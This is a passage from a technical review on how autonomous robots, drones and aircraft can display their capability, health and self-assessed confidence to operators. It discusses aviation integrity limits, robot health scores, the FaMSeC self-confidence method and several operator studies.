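| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 m | 6 s | no |

The pilot learns that the receiver can support an APV-I approach but not a Category I approach. She doesn't need to know how many satellites are in view or how the upper atmosphere is affecting their signals.

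When the result is "unavailable", the position may still be within two metres of the truth, but the receiver cannot bound the error tightly enough to rely on it. The dangerous case is when the true error exceeds both the protection level and the alert limit while the receiver still reports that the operation is available. For the two approaches with vertical guidance in the table, ICAO allows a chance of at most two in 10 million per approach that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, but it accepts a service that is unavailable up to 1% of the time. The far stricter limit on missing or late warnings is sensible for an aircraft that can break off its approach and go elsewhere.

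The figures do not transfer directly to a drone at a bridge because EUSPA assumes a view of the sky with no obstacles higher than five degrees above the horizon. Near buildings, reflected signals can shift the position by a few tens of metres, and EGNOS cannot correct these errors because they are local. A drone designer could still compare a bound with a limit, but would have to work out new bounds for flight near structures.

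### Autoland: CAT 3 SINGLE and CAT 3 DUAL

Airbus aircraft since the A320 show pilots the capability of the automatic landing system on their main flight display. Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001) explains the two labels used for landing in very poor visibility. "CAT 3 SINGLE" means the system is fail-passive, so if it fails, the aircraft stays in trim and on its path, but a pilot has to take over. "CAT 3 DUAL" means the system is fail-operational, so if part of it fails close to the ground, the rest can complete the landing.

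Each label stands for a long list of required equipment. For CAT 3 DUAL on the A320 family, Airbus lists about 25 items, including nosewheel steering, windscreen wipers or rain repellent, and two receivers for the radio beams that guide the landing. According to BAV's *A318/A319/A320/A321 Quick Reference Handbook* (2017), a copy of an A320 handbook for flight-simulator users, CAT 3 SINGLE needs one autopilot and two hydraulic circuits, while CAT 3 DUAL needs two autopilots, three hydraulic circuits and a split electrical supply.

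The electrical supply is split because two autopilots on one source could fail together. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's certification rules, requires "special precautions" to prevent redundant subsystems from disengaging simultaneously.

The label matters because the weather limits for landing depend on it. Airbus's slides for a 2025 ICAO workshop give the minimum distance a pilot must be able to see along the runway. For the lowest approaches, it is 125 metres if the system that steers the aircraft after touchdown is fail-passive and 75 metres if it is fail-operational. Losing one redundant part may therefore rule out a landing when the crew can see 100 metres, but need not when they can see 200 metres.

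The meaning of a fault can also depend on when it happens. Under EASA's rules, a fail-operational system must continue to work as a fail-passive one after the first failure that removes its redundancy. If this happens above the "alert height", which is 100 feet on the A320 and 200 feet on the A330 and A340, the crew must break off an approach that relies on the fail-operational system. Below that height they continue unless a separate autoland warning comes on, because the aircraft is seconds from the ground and a second failure before landing is very unlikely. The crew therefore cannot tell from a list of component conditions alone whether to continue the approach or break it off.

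Even so, the label covers only part of what a landing needs. The system does not monitor every required item, so some failures may leave the label unchanged. The airport, the airline and the crew must also meet their own requirements. Airbus' *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation* (2011) reminds crews to check the airfield's altitude and the slope of the runway. At the time, a few aircraft carried outdated tables of the difference between magnetic and true north. This could restrict automatic landing at airports where the error exceeded two or three degrees, even though nothing on the aircraft had broken.

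### Measuring the robot's behaviour

A dependency map can include only what its designer thought of. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, avoid this problem by measuring how the robot behaves, whatever the cause. They took the idea from hospitals, where staff use vital signs such as pulse and temperature to judge how ill a patient is. From each of five "vitals", they estimate the probability that the robot is "suffering", which means that it is impaired enough to be likely to perform poorly or break down:

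- Progress: how fast the robot's distance from its goal is changing.
- Jerk: sudden changes in vertical acceleration, which suggest that the robot may tip over.
- Localisation error: how long the position calculated from the wheels has been drifting away from another estimate, as happens when the wheels spin in mud. The probability rises by 0.2 per second and reaches 1 after five seconds.
- Speed: how long the robot has been almost stationary or faster than its maximum speed.
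- Laser noise: the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise in the laser scanner's readings.

For laser noise, the probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{suffering} \mid \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(\sigma^2 - 1)}}.$$

This gives about 0.18 at a variance of 0.7, 0.5 at a variance of 1, and 0.88 at a variance of 1.4. Ramesh and colleagues chose the curve after preliminary tests on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot. A variance of about 0.7 had little or no effect on the robot's navigation, but the robot was more likely to stop or fail at about 1.4.

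They then combine the vitals into a single health score. They average the probabilities with equal weights to get an overall probability of suffering, $p_t$, at each time step, then add up $p_t \log p_t$ over a period of time. The resulting score is zero or negative, and they take a higher score to mean a healthier robot.

The formula as printed would score a robot that is almost certainly suffering better than one that is probably fine. It uses $p \log p$ from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty, and there is little uncertainty about a robot that is certainly in trouble. With natural logarithms, the contribution is −0.23 at $p = 0.1$, falls to its minimum of −0.37 at $p \approx 0.37$, and rises to −0.09 at $p = 0.9$. Averaging may keep this from happening often, because $p$ gets that high only when several vitals are bad at once. A designer could avoid the problem by showing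 $1 - p$ instead.

Averaging can hide a severe problem in one vital. If laser noise gives 0.88 and the other four vitals give 0, the average is about 0.18. A robot that can hardly see gets the same score as one with a mild problem in all five vitals.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the score on a Husky that drove itself from one point to another. In simulation, they ran 15 trials in each of ten conditions, with varying amounts of uneven ground and laser noise. Without either, the robot took 40 seconds on average and had a mean health of −0.7. With both, mean health fell to between −1.22 and −1.48. Trials with lower health tended to take longer, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between health and completion time. They also tested a real robot with obstacles, a high-friction mat and laser noise, running 14 trials at each of three levels of difficulty. This robot had no sensor for jerk, so they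 used four vitals. The correlation was −0.77. The robot failed to finish five of these 42 trials, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck or failed.

These correlations are strong, but they partly follow from how the score is defined. A robot that takes longer over the same route must, on average, approach its goal more slowly, and progress is one of the vitals. Speed also counts time spent standing still. The results show that the score follows a robot's difficulties as they happen, but not that a low score early in a run predicts failure later, which is what an operator would most like to know.

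The researchers also set the thresholds by hand for one type of robot. A lighter robot would need different thresholds, for example because a smaller jolt could tip it over. The researchers chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest that later versions could adjust them to suit the context. No operators took part, so the study could not test whether the score helps people judge what a robot can do.

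### Later versions of the health score

Swinton, McGookin and Thomson (2024), in *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover*, adapted the method for a six-wheeled rover. They kept progress towards the target as a measure and added forward acceleration, turning rate, and changes in the voltage the controller sends to the motors. Their software uses the health score to adjust its fault-detection thresholds so that it raises fewer false alarms.

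They tested the method only in simulation, on a model of the terrain in Jezero crater on Mars. Five seconds into a run, they either shifted the rover's heading measurement by 10 degrees or stopped its front left wheel. The health score fell clearly after each fault, but on a winding path it was also affected by planned turns, which the researchers conclude the method needs to handle better. As printed, their formula gives full health both when a fault is certainly absent and when one is certainly present, a flaw similar to that of the earlier formula.

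When the rover's controller compensates for a fault, its health score returns to its level before the fault. Swinton and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since the rover can carry on without help. That is reasonable for judging how well the rover is driving now, but the heading measurement may still be 10 degrees off, and the operator would want to know that before sending the rover somewhere with less room for correction.

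In a pilot study, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023, *Robot Health Indicator*) showed operators the health score as a bar that faded from green through amber to red. Eight people supervised a simulated Husky robot once with the bar and once without. They could switch between autonomous driving and a joystick, and had to compare pairs of rotated objects on a second screen at the same time. With the bar, they drove the robot manually for 65% of the time that it was unhealthy, compared with 45% without it. Completion times were almost identical, but accuracy on the second task fell from 94.6% to 90.1% with the bar.

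The bar seems to have changed what operators did, though not how quickly the robot finished. The evidence is weak because there were only eight participants and each condition used a different course, which may explain some of the difference. The study also measured reliance but not calibration, because it did not ask operators how likely the robot was to succeed. Three operators felt the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. One found red and green helpful but amber confusing, because it did not show which mode of control to choose.

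### One score or a statement for each mission

A health score can reflect problems that no one foresaw, such as wheels slipping on an unusual surface, even without a record of what each component does. It is also quick to read, so an operator with six robots could use it to decide which one to look at first, as Ramesh and colleagues suggest.

The main weakness of a score based on behaviour is that it describes what the robot is doing now, while the operator often has to decide what the robot should do next. Suppose the drone with poor visual positioning is surveying a field on satellite positioning. It flies straight and keeps to its speed, so its score would be high. The score would fall only after the drone had flown under the bridge and lost its position, which is too late to help the operator decide whether to send it there.

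A score calculated from component conditions could change before the flight, but it would be the same for every mission. The drone's five component probabilities average 0.91, which underestimates the chance of success by 7 points for the survey and overestimates it by 32 points for the bridge inspection. No single set of weights would suit both missions, because visual positioning hardly matters for the survey but is essential for the bridge inspection.

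A statement for each mission gives the operator the figure she needs and can name the component that limits it, as in "open-field survey 98%; under-bridge inspection 59%, limited by visual positioning". But it takes far more work to produce. Aviation can do this work because it has a few standard operations with agreed limits, and it tests them at length. According to Airbus, an airline typically has to collect data from about 100 landings before it may use the lowest limits. The maker of an inspection drone may have a dozen customers who each want something different, and little data on any of these uses. If the 0.6 for visual positioning is a guess, so is the 59%, and a coarse label such as "not recommended" would better reflect the uncertainty. The system might also estimate the figures from simulated runs of the mission, but these estimates depend on how well the simulation matches the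 conditions.

The capability statement is a better basis for choosing a mission than the health score, which is most useful as a check on it. If every component reports that it is working but the robot keeps stalling, the cause is probably missing from the map. The display should mark its capability statements as unknown until somebody finds the cause. It should do the same when the operator asks for a mission the designer never mapped, rather than reuse the figure for the mission that looks most similar.

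## Having the system forecast its own success

A dependency map can give a mission's chance of success only after a designer has drawn the map for that mission and assigned a probability to each component. A robot that plans its own actions can also estimate this chance, because its planning software already has a model of each action's likely results. The software can use this model to simulate the mission many times and count the successes. This is a form of self-assessment, the system's own estimate of how well it will do on a mission. The estimate supplements component status. For example, a display could show "60 of 100 simulated deliveries succeeded" next to "lidar degraded", which is useful if the simulation includes the degraded lidar.

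In 2015, Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "Trust Annunciator Panel" to show operators how confident a system was in its own abilities. (Annunciator panels are groups of labelled warning lights, as in a cockpit.) According to Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the panel goes with a model that divides the system's work into sensing, optimisation and verification, and action. With confidence shown for each function, an operator could see, for example, that the system has high confidence in its sensing but low confidence in its plan.

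Experts set the confidence levels by judging in advance where each capability was likely to fail. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that they would have to do this for every scenario the system might encounter.

### Five factors

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, is a method for calculating confidence automatically from information the planning software already has. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain it with a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the software works decides whether to send the truck. FaMSeC gives her five factors:

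- Alignment with user intent: whether the software has correctly translated her wishes into goals, such as preferring a late delivery to a risky one.
- Model and data validity: how well the software's model of the truck, the roads and the gang matches reality.
- Solver quality: how good a plan the software can find with the time and computing power it has.
- Expected outcome assessment: how favourable the likely results of the plan are.
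- Historical performance: how the truck has done on this job and similar ones.

A truck with an excellent plan can still have poor prospects, for instance if the gang can block the only road to the customer. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, an earlier paper by Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), compares this to a capable athlete who is too far behind to win. The difference between a poor plan and poor prospects matters to the dispatcher because more planning time might improve the plan but would not open another road.

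So far the researchers can calculate only solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, they compare the simulated results of the truck's plan with those of a slower, trusted planner. That planner may take too long to run on every new road network, so they train a separate model to predict how well the planner would do.

### From simulated missions to a label

Outcome assessment starts with rewards, which are points the designer assigns to good and bad events. In an experiment by Conlon and colleagues, a simulated robot crosses a grid. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater, and loses 1 for every move. Reaching the goal in 20 moves scores 80, and falling into a crater on the twentieth move scores −120.

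The calculation has five steps:

1. Simulate the mission many times. Conlon and colleagues used 100 runs for each layout of the grid.
2. Add up the rewards in each run to get a total, $R$.
3. Choose the lowest total that the user would accept, $R^*$.
4. Average the amounts by which runs exceed the minimum, counting the other runs as zero, to get $U$. Average the shortfalls in the same way to get $L$.
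5. Combine $U$ and $L$ into a score between −1 and 1, and convert the score to a label.

If $p(R)$ is the probability density of the total reward, then

$$U = \int_{R^*}^{\infty} (R - R^*)\,p(R)\,dR, \qquad L = \int_{-\infty}^{R^*} (R^* - R)\,p(R)\,dR.$$

McGinley and Ahmed (2020), in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, credit the ratio $U/L$ to a 2016 thesis by Matthew Aitken. Israelsen and colleagues convert the ratio to a score with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, this reduces to

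$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\log(U/L)}} - 1 = \frac{U - L}{U + L}.$$

Suppose the robot has equal chances of scoring 80 and −120, and the minimum is zero. Then $U$ is 0.5 × 80 = 40, $L$ is 0.5 × 120 = 60, and the score is −20/100, or −0.2. That is "fair" on Conlon and colleagues' scale, which labels scores below −0.75 "very bad", from −0.75 to −0.25 "bad", from −0.25 to 0.25 "fair", from 0.25 to 0.75 "good", and above 0.75 "very good".

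The minimum determines what counts as success. The doughnut truck gets 1,000 points for a delivery and loses 100 for each time step on the road, so a minimum of zero means delivering within ten steps without getting caught. In one set of 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more than half the time, and the score was negative. The truck was following the best possible plan, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the job.

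### An error in the printed formula

Conlon and colleagues print a different formula:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\int_{R_{\min}}^{\infty} r\,p(r)\,dr}{\int_{-\infty}^{R_{\min}} r\,p(r)\,dr}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\text{ratio}}} - 1.$$

They set the minimum at zero. The upper integral then covers only positive rewards and the lower one only negative rewards, so the ratio is never positive and the score is never negative. For the robot with equal chances of 80 and −120, the ratio is 40/−60, or about −0.67, and the score is 0.32, which now makes the robot "good". The table compares the two formulas for different chances of scoring 80 rather than −120.

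| Chance of success | Original score | Original label | Printed score | Printed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | very bad | 0.00 | fair |
| 10% | −0.86 | very bad | 0.04 | fair |
| 50% | −0.20 | fair | 0.32 | good |
| 90% | 0.71 | good | 1.00 | very good |

The original definition is correct, since a robot that is certain to fall into a crater should not get a "fair" rating. The printed version wrongly leaves the lower part negative, where the original subtracts each reward from the minimum, and wrongly omits the logarithm and its minus sign. If only the lower part were corrected, no robot could score above zero, and one that was certain to succeed would get −1.

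The error is probably only in the printed paper, because some participants saw "bad" and "very bad" labels that the software had calculated from its simulations, and the printed formula cannot produce those labels.

### Labels that hide the chance of failure

Even the correct formula does not give the operator the robot's chance of success. A score of zero means that expected gains and losses balance. With rewards of 80 and −120, they balance when the robot succeeds 60% of the time. This differs from Conlon and colleagues' description of "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations.

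Very different risks can also get the same label. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a system with equal chances of a result of 25 or −5 has a score of 0.67. A system with a result of 10 on 99% of missions and −200 on the rest has a score of 0.66. Both are labelled "good", but the first often fails slightly and the second rarely fails but does so disastrously, so an operator would want to treat them differently.

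For missions that either succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues suggest a version that ignores the size of gains and losses and compares only their probabilities. If the chance of success is $p$, the score is $2p - 1$, so a score of 0.4 means a 70% chance of success. The designer might as well display "70%", since it gives operators the same information.

### Experiments with operators

McGinley and Ahmed summarise an earlier online study in which 255 people decided whether to dispatch the delivery truck on each of 30 jobs. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture by a bandit lost 1 point, and declining to dispatch lost 0.25. Under this scoring, participants should have dispatched the truck whenever its chance of success was above 37.5%. Participants who saw outcome assessment, solver quality or both scored much better than those who saw neither. The reports had a weaker positive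 effect on rated trust and almost none on decision time.

In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, operators could also take over during the mission. The researchers recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant guided a robot across a partly hidden map and could switch between manual and automatic control or abort at any time. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square in automatic mode, and a crater ended the mission in either mode. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting, or 0.1 for every manual move.

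On some tasks the robot displayed a label before setting off, and on others it displayed nothing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either informed labels, which came from the simulations, or random ones. They also assigned participants either a robot that followed its best plan or one that ignored the plan and moved at random about half the time. They did not tell participants which they had.

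Participants failed fewer tasks with informed labels than with none. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22 for this association, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call it moderate. However, their reported chi-squared of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15. The test also assumes the tasks are independent, although each person did several, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

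Participants also aborted more missions when they saw a label. An aborted mission cannot end in a crater, so part of the drop in failures may have come from the additional aborts. Aborting can still be a good decision, because participants who meant to leave the robot in automatic mode lost fewer points on average by aborting whenever the chance of failure was above 60%.

Participants rated their trust slightly higher with informed labels, but the difference was not significant. They gave much higher trust ratings to the robot that drove well than to the one that drove partly at random. The small rise isn't evidence against the labels, because average trust across several tasks cannot show whether participants trusted the robot more when it was likely to succeed.

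To see how participants responded to each label, Conlon and colleagues measured "control proportion". If the robot made $a_{\text{robot}}$ moves by itself and the participant made $a_{\text{person}}$ moves manually, then

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}.$$

The measure runs from −1, when the participant drives throughout, to 1, when the robot does. With 24 automatic moves and 6 manual ones, it is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

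Participants drove more themselves when the robot displayed low confidence, with control proportion significantly lower for the labels "bad" and "very bad" than for "good" and "very good". But they tended to follow the labels whether or not these were accurate, so an inaccurate self-assessment could mislead them.

Control proportion measures reliance, and a high value can be appropriate on a difficult mission. An operator who takes over for three moves beside a crater and lets the robot make the other 27 gets 0.8, although she may have intervened exactly where she should have.

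### When the fault damages the model

Israelsen and colleagues explained in 2018 that the original method for outcome assessment assumes the system's model of the task is perfect. It also assumes that the software has interpreted its instructions correctly, found the best plan and encountered the task before. A fault can make the model inaccurate without changing anything in the software.

Suppose mud has cut the lidar range of the robot on the forest track from 40 metres to 15 (all figures here are invented). If the diagnostics detect this and pass the new range to the model, the robot might reach its destination in 70 of 100 simulated runs. If they miss it, the model still uses the 40-metre range and the robot might succeed in 97. The operator would then see a confident forecast and a green light for the lidar, and she might take them as two independent signs that all is well, even though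 both come from the same missed fault.

Running more simulations reduces the sampling error in the forecast, but not the error in the model. At a success rate of 70%, the sampling error is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 runs and about 1 point with 10,000.

The 2022 experiment seems to have included such a case by accident. As Conlon and colleagues describe the procedure, the software always simulated a robot that followed its best plan, but some of the robots on the screen drove partly at random. The "informed" labels for those robots were therefore based on better driving than the robots showed, much as a forecast made before a steering fault would be if it were still in use afterward. The researchers do not report separately how participants did with these robots.

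FaMSeC's model-validity factor is meant to detect this problem, but the researchers have not yet worked out how to calculate it. Until they do, a designer could have the display mark the forecast as unknown whenever the differences between the robot's movements and the model's predictions stay large.

### Updating the forecast during the mission

A forecast made before departure also goes out of date when conditions change. *Can you do this?* (2020) proposes dialogues in which robots answer questions about their own abilities. It describes an estimate made during the mission as combining progress so far with expected performance on what remains.

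Recalculating the forecast constantly can take too much computing power, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, update it only when something unexpected happens. Before the mission, their software simulates the job and stores a probability distribution for what the robot should observe at each moment. For each observation during the mission, it uses the stored distribution to add up the probabilities of all less likely outcomes. They call this sum the Surprise Index. If it falls to 0.05 or lower, the software simulates the rest of the mission from the robot's current position and reports a new forecast.

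For example, suppose the software predicts a 70% chance that no craters will be in view, 20% for one crater, 7% for two and 3% for three. If the robot sees one crater, the probabilities of the less likely outcomes add up to an index of 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and the software keeps its forecast. If the robot sees two, the only less likely outcome is three craters, so the index is 0.03 and the software makes a new forecast.

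Conlon and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. It could hit craters, and dust zones degraded its sensors and made its movements less predictable. The robot chose the destination with the highest forecast. When the obstacles moved without its knowledge at the tenth time step, robots that updated their forecasts completed significantly more of their 100 deliveries than robots that relied on the first forecast. When the obstacles did not move, updating made no difference. In a second test, forecasts fell after the researchers added obstacles and rose after they removed them.

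These tests show that the method can correct an outdated map, but they do not cover a damaged robot. The forecasting model had the same rules of movement as the simulated world and lacked only the new obstacles. If a real robot had a slipping wheel and its model did not account for the slipping, the surprise test might well detect the unexpected movement, but the new forecast would contain the same error as the old one.

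A blinded sensor could even raise the forecast. If the forecast included three craters and the robot's muddy lidar detects none, the surprise test responds as it would if the craters had been filled in. The software then simulates a clear route and reports higher confidence. It therefore has to account for the sensor's status before it uses the readings.

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues later applied this kind of outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft whose mission is to observe several targets (*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, 2025). They report that the aircraft's self-assessments captured changes in its ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered to the mission.

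### Checking forecasts against results

A robot's forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the missions to which it assigns an 80% chance of success. Calibration alone does not make the forecasts useful, because a robot could achieve it by displaying its overall success rate before every mission. To help an operator choose between missions, the forecasts have to predict outcomes better than that overall rate does.

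Self-assessment did worse in a recent test. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examines how a robot should decide, after something has gone wrong, whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. The diagnosing AI models' confidence "carried no information" about whether each diagnosis was right. Using a single accuracy figure, measured from outside, led to better decisions. The models were diagnosing past failures, so the result does not rule out useful forecasts made before a mission.

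Work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, suggests that the timing of an estimate matters. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tracks confidence through 500 trials. Calibration could improve as the robot progressed and gathered information, but it worsened late in the task. Confidence here was the probability the model gave to its chosen action, and a model can assign a high probability to the next movement even when the robot is unlikely to finish the job. Operators most need a forecast at the start, when they can still choose a different mission.

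*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests estimates made at the start. It compares the robot's average uncertainty on each task with how often the robot then succeeds, mainly by checking whether success is less frequent on tasks with higher uncertainty. This can show which of two tasks is riskier but not how risky either is. If a robot forecast success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% for three tasks but achieved 50%, 40% and 30%, the order would be correct but every forecast would be 40 percentage points too high.

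A separate program can also judge the robot's progress. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) tests an AI model that classifies a task as succeeded, failed or still in progress. The model averaged 93.3% accuracy over 90 checkpoints from three robots. A false report of success gives the operator little reason to check the task again. The paper treats these errors as the harmful ones because the robot may stop too soon or skip a retry it needs.

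A display could show the forecast next to the robot's record so that the operator can compare them. In a user study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) shows people a robot's estimate that it will succeed 3 times out of 5 at putting a drink can in a basket. Below the estimate is the robot's record on a similar task, 7 successes in 10 attempts, with a description of how it failed. Ten attempts are weak evidence, since 7 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%.

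Records also go out of date. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* recommends staging each type of failure before a robot enters service, measuring how accurately the robot diagnoses it, and repeating the measurement whenever the model or the environment changes. The same procedure would suit forecasts of success. The tests should include degraded components, because a success rate measured with a clean lidar does not apply to a robot with a muddy one.

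## Choosing what to display and in how much detail

A designer could display component conditions, a health score, a statement for each mission and a forecast of success, but the operator has time to read only some of them. The table compares these four forms of display, using the example of the drone whose visual positioning is poor and whose other four components are in good order. The confidence figures in the last row are invented.

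| Form of display | Example | What the operator can infer | What she cannot infer | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of component states | "Visual positioning degraded; all others working" | Which part to check or repair | Whether the drone can do the next job | For diagnosis, and for jobs the designer never mapped |
| One overall indicator | An amber light | That something needs attention | What is wrong, or which jobs it affects | For deciding which of several vehicles to look at first |
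| Capability statement for each mission | "Survey 98%; bridge inspection 59%, limited by visual positioning" | Which job the drone is fit for | Anything about a job that is not on the list | For choosing, changing or abandoning a mission |
| Continuous confidence display | A line that falls from 90% to 60% in a minute | That the system has become less sure, and how quickly | Why, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy | For advice she must judge repeatedly as conditions change |

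Most real displays mix these forms.

### Fifty warnings on Qantas Flight 32

When a system fails on an Airbus airliner, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) shows the pilots the name of the failure and the actions to take, with the most urgent failures at the top. A status page then shows the consequences for the rest of the flight, including limits such as a maximum speed, changes to the landing procedure, and the systems that no longer work. A pilot who loses a hydraulic circuit therefore doesn't have to remember everything it powers.

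This works well when there are only a few failures. On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. The debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). By some accounts, the ECAM displayed more than 50 warnings. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's “professional” response* lists the main ones.

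Some messages described capability, such as the loss of automatic landing and of some flight-control protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Others described the condition of a part, such as two failed electrical circuits or low fluid in a hydraulic system. The message that engines 1 and 4 were in a "degraded mode" did not show how much thrust they could still produce. No single message showed whether the aircraft could stop on the runway at Singapore.

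The crew flew a holding pattern east of Changi airport while they worked through the procedures. This took about 50 minutes, even with five pilots in the cockpit (two extra captains were on board for a check flight).

The crew needed more information than the ECAM messages gave them to find out what the aircraft could still do. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the second officer, Mark Johnson, went into the cabin to look at the damage, and passengers pointed out things they had noticed outside. He reported a constant stream of droplets that seemed to come from under the wing near the failed engine, and a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. The ECAM also displayed an instruction to transfer fuel between tanks, but the crew decided not to because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. They tested by hand how the aircraft responded to the controls.

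They also entered the failures into a program that calculates landing distance. At first it gave no result. The crew knew the runway was dry, so they removed the entries that mattered only on a wet one. The program then calculated that the aircraft could land on the 4,000-metre runway with 100 metres to spare. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end.

To choose a runway, the crew most needed the landing distance, which they had to work out themselves from dozens of messages. A display that calculated it automatically could have saved them work, but it would also have given no result at first. The crew could fix that only because they could see the entries and knew which ones to remove. Operators therefore need to be able to inspect and correct the data behind a capability statement. A capability statement can also be wrong about damage that no sensor measures, which is why it was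 useful to send someone to look out of a window.

### Status, reasons and projections in an Army experiment

Boyce and colleagues had 45 college students monitor a simulated robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, as it followed a set path through six scenarios, and asked them questions along the way. The students could not steer or stop the robot.

Three groups of 15 each saw a different version of the display. The status group saw only green, yellow or red icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The reasons group also saw zones on the map that could explain a change in an icon, such as red for radio jamming and green for clear communications. The projection group saw all of this plus icons for the expected condition of each resource at the end of the scenario.

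| Measure | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Average score on why a resource had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Students who found the current-status icons useful | 14 | 5 | 12 |

Trust rose only in the reasons group. Changes in trust differed across the three groups by a just significant margin (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other, and another trust questionnaire didn't show this pattern. The projection group started with the highest trust and finished about level with the reasons group, so the apparent advantage of showing reasons without projections may come partly from where the groups started.

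The status group did badly when asked why a resource had fallen, because their display did not show the reason. Boyce and colleagues considered the question unfair to them and left it out when comparing all three groups, which averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the remaining questions. The status group's low score on that question still matters to designers, because an operator who sees only that communications have turned red cannot tell whether to repair the radio or drive out of a jammed area.

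Projections did not seem to help. None of the 15 students who had the projected icons named them as useful, and 12 named the current-status icons instead. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the two kinds of icon look less alike. The projected icons also did not show what the operator should do about a battery projected to be yellow by the end.

The researchers regard the experiment as a pilot because each group had so few people. It also can't show whether any display improved calibration, because they did not compare the students' trust with how well the robot performed.

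### When added information leads to worse decisions

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a later pair of Army experiments in which 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones because their commander sent messages telling them whether a possible danger on the original route was real or had cleared.

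One group of 20 saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it. A third saw both, along with how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with 60 new participants, in which the map also showed possible dangers on the alternative route. The groups that saw reasons got much longer messages, which covered every danger on both routes and how much weight RoboLeader gave to each.

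| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Experiment 1: trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

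In the first experiment, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong recommendations when they were given the reason. Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues call accepting wrong advice complacency, and conclude that showing the age encouraged it by making the information ambiguous. A participant who read that a report was four hours old still had to guess whether it was true.

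The researchers also suggest that the extra information began to overwhelm people, but their measurements give this little support. The group that saw the age did not report a significantly higher workload than the others, and it reported less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only the reason. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test could, for example, tell some participants how quickly each kind of danger goes out of date.

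Time stamps on status reports could have the same problem. "Lidar last checked 40 seconds ago" helps only an operator who knows how fast a lidar can deteriorate in the current conditions, which is another reason to give each reading an expiry time.

The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave the lowest trust ratings. The group that also saw the age gave significantly higher ratings but accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have chosen the one with the age.

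Participants in the second experiment accepted less wrong advice than those in the first, however much RoboLeader explained, and giving reasons made no significant difference. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. However, participants made fewer correct decisions overall than in the first experiment. Judging by the averages, those who saw the reason without the age rejected nearly 4 of the 12 good recommendations, compared with about 1 in the first experiment. The additional information seems to have made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, though comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one.

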